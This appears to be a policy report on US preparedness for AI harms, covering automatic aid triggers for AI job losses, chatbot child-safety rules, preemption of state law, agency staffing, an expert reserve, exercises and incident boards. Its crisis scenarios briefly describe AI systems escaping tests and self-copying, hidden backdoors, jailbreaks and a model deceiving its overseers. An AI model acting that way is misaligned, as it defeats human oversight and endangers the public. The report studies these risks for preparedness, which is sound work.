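If aid depends on why a worker was laid off, the government has to establish the cause, which can be difficult. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress let lapse in July 2022, workers who lost their jobs because of foreign trade could get income support and training, but only after the Labor Department certified that trade had contributed to the layoffs. Studies disagree about how much the training helped. Proving that AI caused a layoff would often be harder, because there are no customs records for AI use as there are for imports.

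An automatic trigger avoids this problem by releasing aid when an indicator passes a set level. The United States already has one for unemployment. Under the Extended Benefits programme, a state's jobless workers can get up to 13 or 20 extra weeks of payments when unemployment there is high enough and rising.

Suppose Congress picks 20 occupations that AI can largely perform, with 6 million workers in total. Aid will start if average employment in these jobs over three months is at least 5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. Anyone who loses such a job then gets an extra $300 a week for 26 weeks. Employment was steady all last year, but from January it falls by 60,000 a month.

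| Three months ending | Average employment | Change from a year earlier | Aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 5.88 million | −2% | No |
| April | 5.82 million | −3% | No |
| May | 5.76 million | −4% | No |
| June | 5.70 million | −5% | Yes |

The government would publish the June figures in early July, and payments could start that month without a vote. By then 360,000 jobs would have been lost. If each lost job left one person unemployed, the aid would cost about $2.8 billion.

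Averaging over three months delays the aid by a month in this example, but it reduces false alarms. The monthly household survey would include about 2,700 of these 6 million workers. A 5% fall would lower that count by about 136, while chance alone typically moves it by about 52.

Deciding when to stop the aid is also difficult. If employment settled at 5.64 million, a comparison with the year before would show almost no fall by the next summer, and aid would end with 360,000 jobs still missing. Extended Benefits had this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, when unemployment stayed high but stopped rising. In 2010 Congress had to let states compare their rates with those of three years earlier. A fixed baseline would avoid this problem, though it would need occasional revision as occupations change.

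A recession could also set off the trigger, so some of the money would go to people whose jobs had nothing to do with AI. They would still need help, so this seems an acceptable tradeoff for faster aid. A bigger problem is that graduates who can't find a first job usually can't claim unemployment benefits. If AI mainly reduces hiring of young workers, the trigger should also release money for training or for wage subsidies to firms that hire beginners.

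### Restraint or provisional measures

People who want restraint from lawmakers point out that the evidence of harm is weak, because teenagers may seek out chatbots when they are already distressed. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, warns of moral panic. It counts nearly 100 state bills on chatbots and objects to bans for minors, time limits and age checks for every user.

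A ban would also take away something that many young people use. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* of November 2026. Some got bad advice, but others may have had nobody else to ask.

Ambrose nevertheless accepts that recent suicides show a need for effective regulation, and proposes a "child flag". Parents would mark a device as a child's when they set it up, and apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the mark and block that content on marked devices. Adults wouldn't have to show identification. The flag wouldn't protect children who use an unmarked phone, but it's cheap, and the government could adopt it without proof that chatbots cause suicide.

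Officials can also act on weak evidence by imposing a limited rule early, setting an expiry date, and collecting data while the rule is in force. Under drug law, for example, the Drug Enforcement Administration can already ban a new substance for two years, with one extra year if it is working on a permanent ban.

Suppose that in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued, a state had required companion apps to end minors' conversations after an hour. The rule would last 18 months, and it would start six months later for a random half of the accounts. Officials could then compare how often each group wrote about self-harm. Suicide would be too rare to compare even with a million accounts in each group, and some teenagers would move to another app. But by the time the rule expired, the state would know much more than if it had waited for a company to volunteer to run such an experiment.

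Temporary rules can outlast their expiry dates, as parts of the Patriot Act did. In 2018 the Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned substances related to fentanyl. Congress extended the ban repeatedly, then made it permanent in 2025. Renewing that ban might have been right, but a provisional rule on chatbots would be safer if renewing it required officials to publish the data and an outside body to review it. Rasser proposes a similar condition for emergency orders.

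Provisional measures make most sense when they place little burden on users and are easy to reverse, as with crisis referrals or reminders to take a break. A total ban on companion apps for minors, even one lasting 18 months, should require stronger evidence because some teenagers would lose support they rely on.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

States acted first on both harms. Virginia made sharing fake sexual images a crime in July 2019, almost six years before Congress did, though its law applied to individuals, not platforms. New York and California regulated companion chatbots while Congress was still considering bills.

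Since 2025, several federal proposals would have limited this role. In May of that year, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again in November. That attempt also failed, and in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. He also asked for a federal law to override them, but said it should leave state child-safety laws alone.

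In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The override would cover laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A court might have to decide whether a rule about how a chatbot responds to suicidal users concerns the chatbot's development or its use. Stan reported that a Senate draft from September would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care in exchange. A duty of care generally requires reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm.

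Supporters of an override rightly say that following many different laws is costly, and xAI's case against Minnesota suggests that some state laws are badly written. But an override aimed at AI laws would probably leave states their general consumer-protection laws, so attorneys general could still sue and companies would still face 50 sets of officials. The states would mainly lose their fastest tool, the 11-month statute, and have to rely more on lawsuits like the one against Meta.

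Congress could reduce this loss by overriding a state law only once a federal rule on the same harm is in force. The Take It Down Act took 23 months to come into force. If Congress had overridden state companion chatbot laws in January 2025 and its own law had taken as long, no law written for companion chatbots would have bound Character.AI until December 2026, the month its bankruptcy court considers the sale.

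## Staff, plans and exercises

Testing a new model, checking a reported jailbreak and auditing a benefits system all require people who understand AI. The government employs few of them, takes months to hire more, and has barely begun to plan how it would use outside help in an emergency.

### A small staff at CAISI and a shrunken one at CISA

CAISI had slightly more than 20 staff in 2025. Keeping one desk staffed day and night takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and an employee works about 40 of them, less leave. A round-the-clock watch of two people would therefore take about half of CAISI's staff, leaving fewer to test models. By December 2025 CAISI also had 17 tasks to complete under the administration's AI plan, according to Executive Gov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. CAISI asked for help in NIST's *Express Interest in Working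 With CAISI*, offering federal jobs, guest research posts and collaborations with nonprofits.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, though Congress would still have to provide the money. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called the amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, along with removing a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he withdrew both amendments, conceding that nobody yet knew the right figures.

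The centre has also lacked steady leadership. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, temporarily in charge (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In October the White House was planning to move three of CAISI's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

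Critics told ABC News that closer ties to the White House could lead CAISI to soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought the move might bring the centre more influence and money. Direct access to senior officials would probably speed up a response. But the Commerce Department cited CAISI's evaluation to justify its June order against Anthropic, and such an evaluation is less convincing if the evaluators work for the people who want the order.

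CISA is much larger but has lost more people. Layoffs, buyouts and resignations cut its staff from about 3,400 in January 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year. It is now rebuilding, starting with operational teams and regional staff. In September 2026, the agency's chief said that roughly 250 prospective hires were awaiting clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them start work, they will replace about a quarter of those who left.

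### Why hiring takes months

The government takes about 100 days on average to hire someone, although its target is 80. A Secret clearance usually takes several months. A Top Secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence takes at least six months and often more than a year, because investigators interview the applicant's relatives, friends, neighbours and former employers. An agency can grant an interim clearance after an initial check, which may save several months, but some agencies let interim holders do so little that the clearance is barely useful.

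Even the faster hiring routes typically take three to six months. The Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic on 12 June 2026 and lifted it on 30 June. If it had started hiring an outside expert through one of those routes on the day it sent the order, the expert would have arrived between mid-September and mid-December.

Pay is another obstacle. The top base rate on the main federal pay scale was about $163,000 a year in 2025, while leading researchers at AI companies can earn more than $1 million, and sometimes $10 million or more. CAISI's entire annual budget is $10 million. Some experts will accept much less to do public work, especially those who already work for universities or nonprofits. But the government can't expect to permanently employ hundreds of specialists at salaries close to what the companies offer.

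### A reserve of outside experts

Surge capacity means having outside experts whom the government can bring in within days. In 2025 a group of policy researchers published a detailed proposal for creating it. They began with seven crises that they thought could plausibly happen within two to five years:

1. A public model pieces together unclassified facts and reveals gaps in the coverage of American spy satellites.
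2. A Pentagon warning system raises false alarms about an attack and bypasses the analysts who should check them.
3. A foreign government activates a hidden backdoor in the AI system that defends the power grid.
4. An American intelligence agency's hacking agent escapes from a test and copies itself across the internet.
5. Hackers steal and publish the weights of a model that is good at biological design.
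6. Someone jailbreaks a commercial model and uses it to make a new pathogen.
7. A drug company's AI agent designs a poison and tries to persuade people to put it in a reservoir.

The researchers sorted the necessary expertise into eight groups and listed which ones each crisis would require.

| Expertise | Typical work in a crisis | Crises that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and red-teaming | Finding out what a model can do | 7 of 7 |
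| Foundational safety research | Working out why a model misbehaves | 6 of 7 |
| Interactions between agents | Tracing how several AI systems affect one another | 4 of 7 |
| Engineering and hardware | Monitoring computing power and shutting systems down | 4 of 7 |
| Defence against attackers | Removing backdoors and protecting weights | 4 of 7 |
| Data forensics | Finding corrupted or sensitive data | 4 of 7 |
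| Safety governance | Checking a developer's controls against standards | 1 of 7 |
| Application security | Blocking jailbreaks and hidden instructions | 0 of 7 |

The zero is odd, because one of the seven crises starts with a jailbreak, as did the government's dispute with Anthropic in June 2026. A reserve recruited only from this list would have lacked the specialists most useful that month. Recruiting evaluators first is the safest choice, because in almost any crisis officials will want to know what a model can do.

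The government already has several ways to bring in such people temporarily. The researchers thought three were the most useful.

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centres | The agency, the home institution or both | Excludes for-profit companies; the home institution can recall its employee at any time |
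| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | The agency, up to the $163,000 rate, or nobody | The expert may not do the work of the agency's regular staff |
| Schedule A, a set of exceptions to normal hiring | Mostly anyone | The agency | The version for critical needs allows at most 60 days a year |

Agencies can also hire contractors. A new contract takes months to set up, but an agency that already has a contract in place can order specific work within a few weeks.

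To avoid these delays, the researchers recommended a National AI Reserve Corps. It would recruit experts, check their finances and clear them before an emergency. They would keep their ordinary jobs, train with federal agencies perhaps twice a year, and serve up to 130 days in any year the government called them up. The White House, the Energy Department, Homeland Security or NIST could run it. Several researchers at AI companies said they would be less willing to join a Homeland Security programme, because of the department's bureaucracy and its other work. Their reluctance would be a problem if CISA, which is part of Homeland Security, gets the power to shut models down, because it would then need these experts more than any other agency.

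A reserve would be fairly cheap. A new Top Secret clearance costs at least $5,000, so clearing 200 people would cost about $1 million. Calling up 50 of them for three working weeks at the top base rate would cost about $470,000 in pay, less than 5% of CAISI's annual budget. Training and a permanent office would add to this.

Neither Congress nor the administration seems to have created such a reserve. The US Tech Force, which the federal personnel office announced in December 2025, recruits technologists for about two years to fill ordinary government jobs. It could make agencies more competent, but it wouldn't supply 50 specialists within days.

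### Experts who work for the companies concerned

Most of the people the government would want to call on work for AI companies, and many own shares in them. Federal criminal law bars government employees, including temporary ones, from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or their outside employer's. In June, this law would probably have kept an Anthropic engineer from advising the Commerce Department on whether to restore Fable. It might also have barred an OpenAI engineer, whose company could have gained if Fable stayed unavailable, because Anthropic's customers were looking for another model.

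The reserve's members would be "special government employees", a status that lets them keep drawing a company salary but does not exempt them from the conflict-of-interest law. An agency can sometimes grant a waiver, or keep an adviser away from certain documents and meetings. It can also use contractors, whose staff are mostly not covered by the conflict rules for employees. But owning shares in a company gives an engineer the same reason to favour it, whether the engineer is an employee or a contractor.

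Dividing the work would help more. If a customer used a model to attack water pumps, the developer's engineers would be best able to trace the customer's accounts and explain how the safeguards failed. Experts with no stake in the company or its competitors should check those explanations, grade the incident's severity and advise on any order.

Suppose the reserve has 200 members, and 120 of them work for frontier developers. If the government excludes all 120 from advising on an order, 80 remain. If a third of those can't leave their jobs that week, about 53 are available, more than twice CAISI's staff in 2025. To have that many, the reserve would need to recruit heavily from universities, nonprofits and national laboratories, even though the developers have the most experts who have worked with the newest models.

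Citizenship also limits who could join the proposed reserve, because all members would need a security clearance and only citizens can get one. Most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI skills were born abroad. But the evidence in the main incidents of 2026 was in companies' own logs, which are not classified. A second group of reservists without clearances could have read those logs, so the government shouldn't make clearance a condition of joining.

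### Ten recommendations from 2024

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how well the federal government could handle three emergencies: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, or users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. For each, they wrote a plausible scenario, asked how officials would detect the danger and what they could do about it, and looked for gaps.

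In the story about losing control, a company uses a new model that makes its own research about ten times faster. An earlier model had made it two to three times faster. Tests suggest that the new model will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it and break out of the company's computers. The company keeps using it because it fears that a less careful competitor will get ahead. Some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell.

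Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations. None has been carried out in full, though several have led to some progress.

| Recommendation in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Interview developers' employees regularly | No agency has announced regular interviews |
| Staff a hotline with AI security experts | The Super Intelligence Force has assigned an official to build a system for company warnings |
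| Place government auditors inside companies | Anthropic and OpenAI have invited private evaluators, who have no government powers |
| Create an AI emergency unit | No permanent unit seems to exist |
| Build expertise across government | A testing group links several agencies, but CAISI and CISA have lost staff |
| Write plans for specific emergencies | Companies have federal guidance on incidents; the government's own cyber plan dates from 2016 |
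| Hold regular drills | CISA held two AI exercises in 2024 |
| Protect model weights | Mostly left to the companies |
| Clarify which agency does what | The Super Intelligence Force is due to report in February 2027 |
| Set up fast international communication | The United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents |

The testing group is the clearest improvement inside government. CAISI's predecessor founded it in November 2024 with experts from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. It was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The group can combine knowledge of AI with knowledge of hacking or biology, and very few people in government have both. But it does research and testing, and has no power to run an emergency response.

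Interviews with employees might be the best value of the ten. An official who talked to a few of OpenAI's engineers every month might have heard about the agents that reached the internet in late May 2026, well before the Hugging Face break-in. The official should probably come from an agency that can't punish anyone, just as NASA can't punish the pilots who send it confidential reports.

### Preparing abilities instead of predicting crises

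A plan written for one specific emergency works badly if the real one is a little different. Britain ranked pandemic influenza as its top risk from 2008 to 2020, but its preparations did not allow for a disease that people could spread without symptoms, as they did with Covid-19. The surge proposal's story about an escaped hacking agent closely resembled the Hugging Face break-in, but in the story an intelligence agency had built the agent, and the agent copied itself around the world. In the July 2026 break-in, the agents belonged to a private company and did not try to escape human control. Officials following a plan for the imagined case would have called the wrong people and spent their first day searching for copies of the agent.

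*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes starting from what a government needs to be able to do, as defence and disaster planners already do. Mengesha's team first collected 28 scenarios across four types of crisis: AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control, and the use of AI to concentrate power. They chose scenarios that differed from one another, whether or not they seemed likely. The cyberattack scenarios vary in whether anyone intends the harm, how many people have access to the AI, and whether it acts without human approval.

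They then listed 65 capabilities. Each one combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "deployed models". For each scenario, a rater decides whether the capability is applicable, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. The rater also scores its effectiveness (E) and its cost to others (X) from 1 to 3. Officials can then apply different rules to the same scores. A "no-regret" rule looks for capabilities that often help without doing too much damage:

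No-regret score = scenarios in which the capability is applicable, E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2, divided by all scenarios

A "decisive-only" rule counts a scenario only if E = 3 and X ≤ 2. In this invented example with four scenarios, a dash means the capability does not apply.

| Capability | Attack on water pumps | Escaped test agent | Stolen weights | New pathogen | No-regret | Decisive-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
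| Call in outside experts | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | E2, X1 | 100% | 0% |
| Switch off a hosted model | E2, X2 | E3, X2 | E1, X2 | E1, X2 | 50% | 25% |
| Release medical stockpiles | – | – | – | E3, X1 | 25% | 25% |

A government that could have only one of these capabilities would choose the experts under the no-regret rule, and the shutdown power or the stockpiles under the decisive-only rule. A stricter rule accepts only capabilities with X = 1, whose use takes state money and effort but does not hurt anyone else. That rule would suit people who worry about abuse of emergency powers, and in this example it rules out the shutdown power.

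Mengesha and colleagues tried the method on 13 of the 65 capabilities. Bringing institutions together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. They ranked low only under the decisive-only rule, where bringing institutions together counted in 4% of scenarios and containing deployed models counted in 32%. The raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities in time. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once, so a single missing capability could make the response fail.

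These numbers are weak evidence. No capability had more than two raters, and all the raters came from the research team, which says the ranking is tentative. Rating everything would take 1,820 judgements per rater. "Bringing institutions together" may also have scored well because it is so broad that it would help a little in almost any crisis. The choice of scenarios matters too. When the US government derived a list of disaster capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of its 15 scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the list.

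Still, two of the paper's recommendations cost little and don't depend on the scores: governments should name a lead institution for each type of crisis, and check whether they have working contacts at AI companies and in allied governments. The United States could do both before the Super Intelligence Force reports. The country would still need specialised preparations, such as vaccine research and stockpiles, that help in only a few scenarios.

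### What exercises have shown

In June 2024 CISA held its first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. In a tabletop exercise, participants discuss how they would respond as organisers reveal more of an imagined crisis. This one lasted four hours and brought more than 50 people from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia. A second exercise, in San Francisco that September, simulated an attack on an AI system in the financial sector. CISA used the lessons in a playbook published in January 2025. The playbook explains what companies should tell the government about an AI incident and how CISA can share that information, but reporting is voluntary.

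RAND researchers have run exercises in which participants play the president's senior advisers during a series of damaging cyberattacks, without knowing at first whether a foreign government, criminals or AI agents acting on their own are responsible. The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. This suggests that the government should practise identifying attackers and agree on a few steps it can take before it knows who is responsible, such as isolating damaged systems.

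Other exercises cover years instead of hours. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams run governments and AI companies that compete to develop more powerful systems. After 43 games, its facilitators reported in 2024 that races between teams tended to be destabilising and that cooperation was important for avoiding disaster. But the designers set the danger of a race when they wrote the rules, so the games are better evidence of how people behave under pressure than of how dangerous a real race is.

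A successful tabletop exercise is weak evidence that a real response would work. If a plan works in three exercises out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That figure also assumes the exercises are realistic. In a real crisis, the right official may be on a plane, a company's lawyers may refuse to hand over records, and nobody announces which facts are important. Organisers may also avoid a scenario that would embarrass their own agency.

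Exercises can reveal faults, but someone then has to fix them. From January to August 2019, the federal health department simulated an influenza pandemic with 12 states and many other federal agencies. Participants were confused about which agency was in charge, and found that the country couldn't quickly produce enough protective equipment. Both problems remained when Covid-19 arrived a few months later.

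An unannounced drill would reveal more than a discussion. An official could phone CISA at 2 a.m. with a mock report that a model was helping someone attack water pumps. Observers would measure how long it took to reach a person with authority, contact the developer, close a test account and warn 20 volunteer utilities. Repeating the drill every few months would show whether the response was getting faster. The drills would also safely test whether officials ask for evidence before they order a shutdown.

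### Investigating what went wrong

Air-crash investigation is the usual model for learning from a disaster. The National Transportation Safety Board is independent of the agency that regulates airlines, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It usually publishes a preliminary report within about 30 days and a full one after a year or two. It can demand evidence but can't order changes, and courts can't use its conclusions about the cause to award damages. Manufacturers and airlines lend it technical staff, who work under its direction, but the board alone decides the cause. An AI board could use company engineers in the same way, which would ease the conflict-of-interest problem.

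The closest thing to such a board for computer security was the Cyber Safety Review Board, which Homeland Security set up in 2022 with 15 members from government and industry. It published three reviews, which covered a flaw in the widely used program Log4j, a gang of young hackers called Lapsus$, and a 2023 intrusion in which Chinese hackers read senior American officials' email. The third review took about eight months, and in it the board concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and had an inadequate security culture. Heather Adkins, a Google executive and the board's deputy chair, recused herself from that review because Google competes with Microsoft.

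The board had no power to demand documents, its members had other full-time jobs, and some were senior officials from agencies that might have made mistakes. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that had broken into American phone companies' networks, and never finished the investigation.

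No equivalent body seems to have replaced it, so the main published inquiries into the Hugging Face break-in came from OpenAI and the outside evaluators it let in. Within a month, a board with the power to demand logs and messages could probably have found out when OpenAI realised its agents were responsible and when it told the government.

It should also be able to investigate the government's own actions, including the disputed grounds for the June order against Anthropic. Its findings could improve the next order, and would be equally useful to people who think officials overreacted and people who think they acted too slowly.

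Such a board could also study gradual harm if Congress let it open an inquiry without waiting for an accident. The transportation board already looks for patterns across many crashes. An AI board could similarly examine a sample of rejected benefit claims from several states to find out whether the same model had made the same mistake in all of them.
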